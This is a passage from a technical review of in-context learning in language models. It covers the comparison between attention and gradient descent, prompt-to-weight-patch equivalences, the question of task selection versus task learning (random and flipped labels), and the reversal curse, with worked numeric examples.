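Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit y = 2x, and the query 3. A learner with one weight w predicts w times the input. Let w start at 0, and let the loss be half the squared error, summed over both examples. The gradient is the sum of (prediction − target) × input:

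(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10.

With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1, and the prediction for the query is 3.

Now give the same numbers to a linear attention layer. Each example is one token that holds both an input and an output. The layer uses the example's input as the key, its output as the value and the new input as the query. The key-query matches are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The layer multiplies each value by its match, adds up the results and scales the sum by 0.1:

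0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3.

The two numbers agree because both procedures do the same multiplications in a different order. Gradient descent combines the examples into w and then multiplies by 3. Attention multiplies each example's input by 3 first, so w never appears anywhere. (If w starts at some other value, the attention values have to be the errors, target minus prediction. With w at 0, these are simply the outputs.)

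The exact answer is 6, which one step of size 0.2 reaches. Adding a second layer also brings the prediction closer. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the first layer also updates the example tokens by subtracting from each output what the learner already predicts. With w at 1, this leaves outputs of 1 and 2. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5, which is exactly the result of two ordinary gradient steps.

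This shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, mostly with ten examples of ten numbers each. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent and made almost identical predictions, even when the inputs were scaled differently than in training. Weights halfway between the trained and the constructed ones worked equally well.

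Ahn and colleagues proved nearly the same result. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they showed that the best possible weights carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different step sizes in different directions.

With several layers, the trained models did better than plain gradient descent. They had also learned to transform the inputs to correct for the loss being steeper in some directions than in others. Adding feed-forward layers let the models fit curves, because a curve such as y = x² becomes a straight line once an earlier layer has computed x². Real text does not pack an input and its output into one token, but von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that trained transformers first merge the two and then learn from the merged tokens. The researchers call such a transformer a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained model that itself runs an optimisation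 process.

Softmax is an obstacle to carrying the construction over to ordinary transformers. With softmax, the layer in the worked example would return a weighted average of 2 and 4, which can't exceed 4, so other weights in the model would have to scale the result up to 6. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax attention may instead learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the product of two inputs with another measure of their similarity.

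Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain "only a limited part of a complex process". In a comment on *Paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, an Alignment Forum post about the work, von Oswald claimed a mechanistic understanding only for attention-only transformers and the simple problems studied. Another post on the forum, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, objects that the paper's title and abstract invite readers to think of GPT, while the experiments use toy models, usually with one layer. The objection is fair, but it does not undermine the capacity claim, which both a proof and a matching experiment support for linear regression.

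### Looking for it in pretrained language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the claim about real language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, starting from the same rearrangement. A gradient step on a weight matrix adds the product of an error signal and an input for each training example. When the new matrix multiplies a new input, these products have the same effect as linear attention with the error signals as values, the old inputs as keys and the new input as the query.

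Dai and colleagues read the equation in the other direction. If one drops softmax from an attention head in a language model, the examples in the prompt contribute a matrix

ΔW = the sum of value × key over the example tokens,

which adds to the matrix that the head would have applied without them. They call the values "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

The algebra alone cannot support that description, because any keys and values produce such a matrix. In the worked example, the values were errors because von Oswald and colleagues chose weights that made them errors. The equation doesn't guarantee this for a pretrained model, so the case for the description depends on Dai and colleagues' experiments.

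The experiments used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification tasks. Each model got up to 32 examples, either in the prompt or through one pass of fine-tuning in the same order. Fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices. Among the test items that fine-tuning got right and the original model got wrong, prompting also got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.

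Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a method that gets nearly everything right will also get most of another method's correct answers right. Prompting worked much better than fine-tuning. On one set of sentences to classify as positive or negative, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, and prompting raised it to 92.7%.

A more direct test compared how prompting and fine-tuning changed the output of each attention layer. The average cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, against about 0 for random changes. Dai and colleagues also applied momentum, a technique in which an optimiser averages recent gradients, to attention values. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. As they point out, this change also strengthens the influence of recent text, which could explain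 the gain without any gradient descent.

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a better baseline, the same kind of model with random weights. An untrained model cannot learn in context, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. They also corrected the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to length 1 before subtracting the original output, which left part of the original in both differences, so two unrelated random changes could have a similarity of 0.25.

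With the corrected measure, the trained and untrained models both averaged about 0.09 over five tasks. On a second measure, which compares changes in the attention pattern, the trained model averaged 0.22 against the untrained model's 0.15, but it was ahead on only three of the five tasks. These results remove most of the support that Dai and colleagues' experiments seemed to give.

Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural problem they call layer causality. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output, so the gradient for layer 5 depends on layer 6 and everything after it. In a forward pass, however, the model computes layer 5 before layer 6. They tried a version of gradient descent that respects this order by updating each layer from the error in that layer's own prediction of the next token. Average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for the attention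 outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the attention patterns. These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out side effects, such as larger updates.

Their paper is especially useful for separating two meanings of "gradient descent". In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, the transformer improves a small inner model, the w of the worked example, whose effect exists only in the activations. Dai and colleagues' claim is about the gradient of the language model itself, with its billions of weights. Layer causality is a serious problem for that claim but hardly matters for the inner model, because the gradient for fitting a straight line is simple enough for one layer to compute.

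Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. The order of examples in a prompt affects the model's output, but it has no effect in plain gradient descent, which averages over all the examples before each update. Deutch and colleagues reply that training on the examples one after another, as Dai and colleagues did, easily removes this discrepancy. But Shen and colleagues had also compared prompting with SGD and Adam, two common optimisers whose results can depend on order. When they arranged eight news-classification examples in ten orders, the output probabilities varied considerably more with prompting than with either optimiser.

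They also compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting with those after fine-tuning on the same examples. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the lists from models fine-tuned with different learning rates and training times mostly overlapped little with one another too. The fine-tuning also made up to 200 passes over at most eight examples, whereas the theory predicts a resemblance to a few gradient steps. These small runs had probably overfitted, since accuracy on the news task was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512.

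Shen and colleagues also tried to test the inner-model version by training only the value matrix of a single layer. This did not match prompting either, but they could not search every subset of the weights where an inner model might be. They also argue that the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, and the real ones are not. That figure applies to the simplest version of the construction. As von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match, so versions with far fewer zeros exist.

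A more basic objection is that Garg, Akyürek, von Oswald and their respective colleagues all trained transformers on the same family of problems they later tested them on. A language model trains on text that contains few neat lists of inputs and outputs, and the dispute is over whether training on such text leads to the same algorithm.

### Later evidence from real models

More recently, some researchers have looked for signs that models learn from errors, without assuming any particular algorithm. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, used an effect from the psychology of language. After reading "I gave a book to her", people are more likely to use the same structure instead of writing "I gave her a book". The effect is stronger when the structure is unusual for the verb they read it with. Learning from errors predicts this, because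 a more surprising sentence produces a larger error and so a larger update, as in the toy example.

Off-the-shelf language models show the same pattern, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is a form of error-driven learning. This makes it similar to gradient descent, but a system that revises probabilities by Bayes' rule would also change more after a surprising sentence.

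In a follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the error inside the model. They extracted steering vectors, like the task vectors and function vectors described earlier, from Llama models that had read such sentences. The vectors contained information about how far the sentence departed from the verb's usual structure. When the researchers edited this information directly, the models' preferences shifted as an error-driven update would predict. Adding the unedited vectors, however, did not reproduce the stronger effect of surprising sentences, so the models did not use the information when they received it this way. Some other part of the original computation may produce the effect, since a single added vector does not capture everything that happens when a model reads a prompt.

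*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the comparison to reinforcement learning. Each prompt contains one task, several earlier answers and a score for each answer. Kaneko and Baldwin prove that a linear attention layer can add up the answers, weighted by their scores, much like REINFORCE, the simple reinforcement learning method from the toy example. The match is exact only in a simplified model where scores are measured relative to their average and the output layer leaves its input unchanged.

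In five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, answers with higher scores tended to gain more probability. On reading comprehension and mathematics, the rank correlations were between 0.49 and 0.74. They fell to about zero when Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the scores, so the models were using the scores. Prompting and REINFORCE training on the same answers also shifted the output probabilities in similar directions. But the prompts ended with an instruction to produce a higher-scoring answer, and any model that follows instructions should then favour whatever resembles the best answers so far. We would therefore expect similar behaviour whether or not the model computes anything like a gradient.

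The most detailed study of the mechanism is evidence against gradient descent. Gao and Gao's circuit for arbitrary labels looks up matching examples, and none of its steps resembles a gradient update. But a lookup can also be gradient descent, as in the worked example, where linear attention weights each example in proportion to its match with the query. A lookup is gradient descent when its values are related to the errors in a specific way, and nobody has found that relation in a pretrained language model.

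### Rewriting a prompt as a change of weights

The equivalence claim is about the model's output and leaves open the mechanism that produces it. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any context and any token, one can remove the context, change some weights in the feed-forward part of a transformer block, and get exactly the same output. The paper calls this change implicit because the model's actual weights stay the same.

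The proof takes only a few lines in the simplest case. Let a be the attention layer's output for a token when the context is absent, and a + δ its output when the context is present. The vector δ is then everything that the context contributes. The feed-forward part begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W, which with the context gives W(a + δ). To get the same result from a alone, one needs a matrix M such that

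(W + M)a = W(a + δ), or Ma = Wδ.

Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

M = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the squared length of a, and aᵀ is a written as a row. Multiplying M by a gives Wδ again, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels. Dherin and colleagues call M the minimal token-patch. It has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

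For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Suppose that the attention output is a = (1, 1) without the context and (3, 2) with it, so δ = (2, 1). Then:

1. With the context, the feed-forward part computes W(3, 2) = (1 × 3 + 2 × 2, 0 × 3 + 1 × 2) = (7, 2).
2. The patch has to supply Wδ = (1 × 2 + 2 × 1, 0 × 2 + 1 × 1) = (4, 1).
3. The squared length of a is 1² + 1² = 2, so M has the rows (4, 4)/2 = (2, 2) and (1, 1)/2 = (0.5, 0.5).
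4. W + M has the rows (3, 4) and (0.5, 1.5). Multiplied by (1, 1), it gives (7, 2), the same as with the context.

A real transformer block also carries the attention output past the feed-forward part and adds it back at the end. To account for this, Dherin and colleagues add δ to the bias, a list of stored numbers that the block adds to its output. Adding this vector resembles inserting a function vector. They then apply the patches one layer at a time, so that each layer receives the input it would have received with the context.

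They checked the result in a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the blocks' outputs agreed to about one part in a million. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to the designs of models such as Gemma, Llama and Mistral, many of which have no bias to absorb δ. In one test, they asked Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With 32-bit numbers, a patched copy that was not given the request chose the same tokens. With less precise 16-bit numbers, it agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version of the patch raised this to 100%.

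These checks confirm the algebra and show that it can hold despite rounding errors, but they are not evidence that the model has learned anything. The theorem gives a patch for any prompt, including nonsense, and for any weights, including the random weights of a network before training. It also holds when a recurrent network replaces attention.

### What the equivalence leaves out

Dherin and colleagues go further and describe the patches as a learning process. The patch changes with each token added to the context, and they show how to write each change as a step of gradient descent. They also grant that this is true of any sequence of changes that add up. Suppose a weight goes from 0 to 5 and then to 3. A gradient step with step size 1 subtracts the slope of the loss from the weight, so the first change is a step on the loss −5w and the second is a step on the loss 2w. One can always invent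 such a loss after the fact, and it need not have anything to do with getting answers right.

Dherin and colleagues are therefore interested in what the changes contain. Each change measures how much one more token alters the attention output, and is zero if the token has no effect. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the invented loss becomes the ordinary squared error, and the patch gives the same prediction as one gradient step on the examples. This recovers von Oswald and colleagues' result, under much the same restrictions.

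To test whether the patches track real learning under softmax, Dherin and colleagues compared them with fine-tuning. They trained a one-layer transformer on linear regression, then gave it more and more examples of a new rule, either in the prompt or as training steps on its first feed-forward matrix. Both methods reduced error on new inputs similarly, and the implicit and explicit updates pointed in very similar directions. This experiment supports the claim that in-context learning can resemble fine-tuning better than the theorem does, because the algebra doesn't guarantee the resemblance. But the network had only one layer, took pairs of numbers as inputs, and was trained only on regression, so the result supports the capacity claim far more than any claim about language models.

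The patch also depends on the token it applies to. In the example above, M works for a = (1, 1). For a token whose attention output without the context is (1, −1), the same M contributes (2 − 2, 0.5 − 0.5) = (0, 0), however much the context would have changed that token, so it needs its own patch. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the patches for every word of the Mars forecast, which required first running the original model with the full prompt. The patches also differ from layer to layer. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, compared the patches for the last token in different blocks of a transformer and found no consistent structure at any point in training.

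Dherin and colleagues looked for a single patch that works approximately for every token. They computed exact patches for up to 100 sample queries with the same context, then found the one fixed matrix that best reproduced their effects, which they call a "thought patch". In a one-layer regression model, it came closer to the effect of the real context as the number of sample queries grew, including on queries they had not used to compute it. Whether such a patch can replace a long prompt in a language model is a practical question that belongs with the methods that actually write a context into the weights. The need for an approximation is a difference from ordinary fine-tuning, which produces one set of weights that handles every later input.

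Goldwaser and colleagues state that the existence of a patch does not imply that a transformer "explicitly executes this exact learning algorithm". Infinitely many patches have the same effect, and in theory a patch to the last layer alone could reproduce the whole effect of a prompt. We therefore cannot use the equivalence to identify where in the network the learning happens.

### What would make them one process

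Of the three claims, only the one about practice could mean that in-context learning and gradient training are the same process, and only in the strong form that Dai and colleagues gave it. A pretrained model would have to compute in its forward pass roughly the weight changes that backpropagation would make, and then answer as if those changes had been made. The untrained baselines weaken the best evidence for this, and layer causality makes it unlikely. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes an attempt to train models so that a gradient update has the effect of a prompt, which would hardly be necessary if updates and prompts already had the same effect.

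Language models might still run gradient descent on a small inner model while they read a prompt. Regression transformers do something very close to it, and the work on surprising sentences suggests that errors matter in real models as well. If language models do this, in-context learning would share its algorithm with training, but it would improve a temporary model in the activations and leave the language model's weights unchanged.

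## Whether the prompt teaches a new task or selects one already learned

The examples in a prompt may contribute a lot or very little, whatever algorithm the model runs when it reads them. A model that completes the prompt "hello → bonjour, thank you → merci, goodbye →" learned French in pretraining, and the examples only indicate that the user wants a translation. Brown and colleagues left open whether all few-shot learning is like this, and researchers have disagreed about it since.

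### What would count as learning

Part of the disagreement is over the word "learning". If it means getting better at a task through experience, then a model learns in context whenever examples raise its accuracy, as they did for GPT-3 on TriviaQA. This broad definition also covers the French prompt, where the examples are only a hint.

If learning requires a lasting change in the learner, in-context learning doesn't qualify, because its effect disappears when the software clears the context. This follows from the definition, so no experiment on prompts could change it. The definition is also odd, because the same computation would seem to count as learning if a provider saved the prompt's cache and reloaded it a week later.

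It is more useful to define learning as acquiring something the learner did not already have, because experiments can then help settle whether a model learns from its prompt. The weights contain nothing about Zorvathine, so that information must come from the sentence in the prompt. It is harder to tell with tasks. When a model reads a few labelled examples and then labels new items correctly, it may have worked out the rule from the examples, or it may have already had the rule and used the examples only to select it.

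### The prompt as evidence about a hidden task

Xie and colleagues gave the selection view a mathematical form. They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept", which governs what tends to follow what. A short biography, for example, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the rest of a document well, a model has to infer its concept from the opening sentences, and it can do the same with a few-shot prompt. Its prediction is then an average over concepts:

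P(answer | prompt) = the sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt).

The last factor is the probability of a concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that concept.

Take their prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". Suppose there are only two concepts, nationality and occupation, with initial probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose also that after any name, the correct nationality has probability 0.8 under the nationality concept and 0.1 under the occupation concept.

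1. Without the examples, the odds are 1 to 4 against nationality. The probability of "Polish" is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.
2. "German" is eight times as probable under nationality, so the odds become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1 in favour. The probability of "Polish" rises to 0.57.
3. "Indian" multiplies the odds by eight again, to 16 to 1. Nationality now has a probability of 0.94, and "Polish" has 0.76.

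The prediction has improved enormously, yet the examples contain nothing about Curie. The model already had both the fact and the pattern.

Few-shot prompts jump abruptly between examples, as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", in a way that ordinary biographies don't. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the model still infers the right concept, as long as the evidence within each example outweighs the confusion from the jumps. The proof assumes that the concept was present in pretraining. To test how much this matters, they trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. It also failed when the training text had a single concept, which left the network nothing to infer.

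*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) analysed a similar mixture of hidden tasks and concluded that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". Both results describe idealised models. Real models may not follow Bayes' rule, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, under which a forecast is not expected to drift in a particular direction as data arrive. The property holds for a Bayesian forecaster who regards the order of the data as irrelevant, because expecting a drift would be a reason to change the forecast at once. Violations therefore count against exact Bayesian inference, but a model could still select a task by cruder means.

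### Random labels and training priors

If a model gets its task from the labels in the prompt, random labels should greatly reduce its performance. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 datasets and six models, from one with 774 million parameters to GPT-3. They gave each model 16 examples and replaced every label with a random choice from the possible labels, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Performance fell by only 0–5 points in nearly every case, averaging 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

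Other changes lowered scores more, by 3–16 points in most set-ups when the example inputs were replaced with unrelated sentences, and by 5–16 points when the labels were replaced with random English words and the model predicted the label directly. Apparently, the examples showed the model what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how to format the answer, while the model had learned to link a glowing review with "positive" in pretraining. This fits Xie and colleagues' theory, in which the inputs also carry evidence about the concept.

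Min and colleagues found that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt in the strict sense of capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels, but that they do under a broader definition that includes adapting to the format and the range of labels.

Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that a prompt can select memorised text as well as learned tasks. Putting examples in the prompt made models reproduce more memorised training data, and the examples had most of this effect even without their labels. When examples improved performance, the improvement correlated very strongly with this memorisation. The correlation doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from recall, but it is a reason to distrust results on old public datasets, which models may have memorised.

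*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* by Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) is the most recent statement of the selection view. It argues that models solve tasks by "context-directed extrapolation", which means they extend patterns from their training data and the prompt determines which patterns they use. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", the base version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters answers 12. This isn't ordinary addition, but the model can already add two numbers and add one more, and the examples lead it to do both. In models fine-tuned to follow instructions, a plain request can replace the examples.

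Their evidence includes work in which models did worse on familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules, such as arithmetic in base 9. They also say their account would be incomplete if a model kept applying its knowledge to new problems after the context had ruled out any help from training patterns.

This condition is hard to test because one can describe almost any success as a new combination of old parts. People also build new skills out of old ones, and we still call that learning. The failures that Bonial and colleagues cite come mainly from models from 2023 and 2024, and they exclude agents and models with tools from their account, so we can conclude little from it about many of the systems in use in late 2026.

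### Flipped labels and unfamiliar tasks

Flipped labels are a better test of whether a model can learn a rule than random labels, which contain no rule to learn. If every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative review is labeled "positive", the examples follow a consistent rule that contradicts what the model learned in pretraining.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues ran this test with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the flipped rule would get 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer more than three times out of four. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to the level of guessing. The researchers also tried "foo" and "bar" as labels, which reduced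 accuracy a lot in small models but only a little in large ones.

Fine-tuning on instructions made Google's PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but less likely to follow flipped labels. With flipped labels, the original models' accuracy dropped as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned models' accuracy never fell below guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning a model on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored its ability to follow flipped labels, although the fine-tuning data contained no flipped labels. How much a model relies on its prompt over its weights therefore depends partly on how developers trained it.

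Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, retested random labels and measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer as well as accuracy. A model can keep the same first choice while assigning it a much lower probability, which accuracy does not measure. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, random labels lowered the probability of the right answer on all nine tasks. The drop grew with the number of examples, so Min and colleagues, who mostly used 16, would have seen only part of it.

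Kossen and colleagues then built a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who wrote each one. All but one of the models they tried did better than chance. A model may know from pretraining that people have different writing styles, but it could only have learned these two people's styles from the prompt, which meets even the strict definition of learning a task.

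In the same experiments, however, models learned flipped labels only to some extent. They stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, even with as many examples as the context window could hold. Models also gave more weight to recent examples. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, they favoured whichever kind came last, whereas an ideal learner would weight both equally.

Longer context windows removed some of these limits. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 8,192 examples. With enough examples, the model overcame preferences from pretraining and performed about as well as a fine-tuned model. The researchers also tested translation from English into Bemba and Kurdish, where the model was weak. Ten examples helped only a little more than one, but 997 sentence pairs, about 85,000 tokens, improved the score by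 15.3% for Bemba and 4.5% for Kurdish, enough to beat the best specialised systems. A handful of examples would be enough if they only had to identify the task as "translate into Bemba". The continuing gains suggest that the model was also learning words and constructions from the sentence pairs.

On competition mathematics, however, the same model did at least as well with a long list of problems without solutions in the prompt as with problems and their solutions. There the examples do seem to select something the model had already learned, presumably because pretraining had covered so much mathematics.

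A better-known demonstration involved Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro could translate it after reading a grammar book, a word list and about 400 sentence pairs in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the book's benefit came from its translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. Even so, the model had learned something new from its prompt.

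Small open models, such as those that Gao and Gao studied, now learn arbitrary labels routinely. Flipped labels remain harder, and the results vary. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested learned them to some degree, including models with little more than a billion parameters. But in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B eight examples with flipped sentiment labels, and it followed them only about half the time, no better than guessing. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, but eight examples may be too few. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model adopted flipped labels but needed many more examples than it needed to adopt a persona. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also reports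 that models had severe difficulty with flipped labels from prompting alone and did much better after fine-tuning.

These models are weak by the standards of late 2026. The trends with model size and number of examples suggest that frontier models flip labels more readily. A model that reasons before it answers can also write down the reversed rule and then apply it. Instruction tuning may make models less likely to flip labels, as it did in PaLM.

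### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring task recognition and task learning as separate abilities. Random labels test task recognition, because a model can still do well if it identifies a task it has already learned. Arbitrary symbols as labels test task learning, because the model can get the mapping only from the prompt. Small models could recognise tasks, and neither greater size nor more examples improved this much. Task learning appeared in larger models and improved with more examples. This explains much of the conflict between the earlier results, since Min and colleagues had mostly tested models that could do little more than recognise tasks. Kossen and colleagues found that even small models react to random labels, which suggests that the division by size is less sharp than Pan and colleagues thought.

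What a model can learn from its prompt also depends on the variety of tasks in its training. Raventós and colleagues (2023) used the line-fitting problems described earlier, but drew all the training sequences from a fixed list of rules and varied the length of the list. With a short list, the transformer behaved as if no other rules existed. Once the list was long enough, it could also solve problems with new rules. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) uses the term "true" in-context learning only for this second case.

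In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same two strategies in three kinds of problem. The simplest uses urns of coloured balls. The model sees a series of balls from one urn and must predict the next colour. Suppose training used only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the prompt shows ten red balls in a row. A memorising predictor assigns almost all probability to the 80% urn, so it gives red a probability of 80%, and more red balls never push it higher. A generalising predictor treats every mixture of colours as possible. With two colours and no initial preference among mixtures, it gives red a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, and approaches 100% if the red balls continue.

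Both predictors use Bayes' rule and differ only in which possibilities their priors include. The Bayesian account therefore does not by itself show that the prompt selects a task already learned. Xie and colleagues' networks failed on new concepts because training had limited them to five. The generalising predictor also selects, in a sense, but from a continuum of urns, nearly all of which were absent from its training. Any statistical method that fits a number to data does the same, and this is normally called learning.

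In all three kinds of problem, transformers moved from memorising towards generalising as the number of training tasks grew. With an intermediate number of tasks, they first generalised and then gradually shifted to memorising as training continued, which is the fading that Singh and colleagues observed. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both changes as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising fits the training data better, but it is a more complex solution, and its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Training favours simple solutions at first, but accuracy counts for more as the model sees more data. A formula based on this idea, with three fitted parameters, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly without access to their weights.

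Ordinary text contains a few very common tasks and a huge number of rare ones, so we should expect language models to sometimes select a task they have already learned and sometimes learn a new one from the prompt. This mixture may have a drawback. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find that training distributions with heavy tails, in which extreme cases are relatively common, help a model select the right task when the prompt differs from its training data, but make it generalise worse, especially from little data.

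### Learning as generalisation

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, applies a definition from learning theory. A learner has learned a task if, after seeing examples, it will probably make few errors on new ones, even when the new ones come from a different distribution. The definition doesn't mention weights or permanence, so in-context learning can qualify, and the question becomes how well models generalise.

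De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two open models on nine tasks made mostly of artificial symbols, such as checking whether a string contains an even number of zeros, so the models had little to recognise from pretraining. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned the task could score at most 95%. With the best prompts, the models averaged 94% at finding a fixed pattern in a string, but only 63% at checking a route through a maze and 16% at adding up the balance of a vending machine. The models usually needed 50 to 100 examples to reach their best scores, far more than the handful implied by "few-shot".

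One result counts strongly against pure selection. When de Wynter replaced the task instructions with random words but left the examples intact, accuracy started low and then nearly caught up as the number of examples grew, so the models were getting the task from the examples. But accuracy fell as the test items became less like the examples, and it fell most when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

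The standard is demanding. Learning theory usually tests a learner on data from the same source as its examples, and the conventional methods that de Wynter ran for comparison, such as decision trees, also got worse on unfamiliar data in every task but one. If such brittleness disqualified language models as learners, it would also disqualify much of machine learning. Still, the language models were not especially good learners, since their average performance was below that of the conventional methods on half the tasks. De Wynter did not test reasoning models, but expects them to do better while remaining brittle and uneven across related tasks.

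## What models infer from facts learned in training and facts read in the prompt

A person who learns that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled can also answer "Which metal melts when cooled?" Language models do this easily when the fact is in the prompt, but often can't when they learned the fact through training.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, with each fact given in thirty wordings. For thirty of these people, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another thirty, the description came first. When the questions followed the trained order, the largest model produced the right description 50% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. When the questions reversed the order, its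 accuracy was 0.0% for the first group and 0.1% for the second. Given a description from the first group, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training data.

Berglund and colleagues tried models of different sizes, a dataset more than ten times as large, and extra celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, as a hint that such facts are reversible. None of these helped the models reverse facts learned in training. But when they put each fact in the prompt, along with three worked examples of the task, GPT-3 models of every size reversed at least 96% of the facts.

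Something similar happens with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. But Llama 1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

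### Why training stores a fact in one direction

A very small model shows how this can happen. Its vocabulary has four tokens, "Daphne", "Uriah", "director" and "composer". It reads one token and predicts the next, using one weight for each ordered pair of tokens, so it has sixteen weights. They all start at 0, so each possible next token has a probability of 0.25.

Now the model trains on "Daphne → director" with a learning rate of 1. By the update rule from the earlier toy example, the weight from "Daphne" to "director" rises to 0.75, and the other three weights from "Daphne" fall to −0.25. The probability of "director" after "Daphne" rises to about 0.48. The four weights from "director" do not change, because "director" was not the input, so its activation was 0. The probability of "Daphne" after "director" therefore stays at 0.25, however many times the model trains on this example. Training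 on "Uriah → composer" and "composer → Uriah" would not change this probability either, because those steps change other weights.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed a more general version of this model, in which each token is a list of numbers and different tokens share weights, so learning one direction could in principle help with the other. They proved that when the lists are long enough to be nearly unrelated to one another, the error on the trained direction can become arbitrarily small while the error on the reverse stays large, even if the model has seen every other pair in both orders. They found the same asymmetry in one-layer transformers, under some simplifying assumptions, and confirmed it in experiments on multi-layer transformers.

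Berglund and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for large models. Training on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A. Changing the representation of B as well would help the model predict A from B later, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A.

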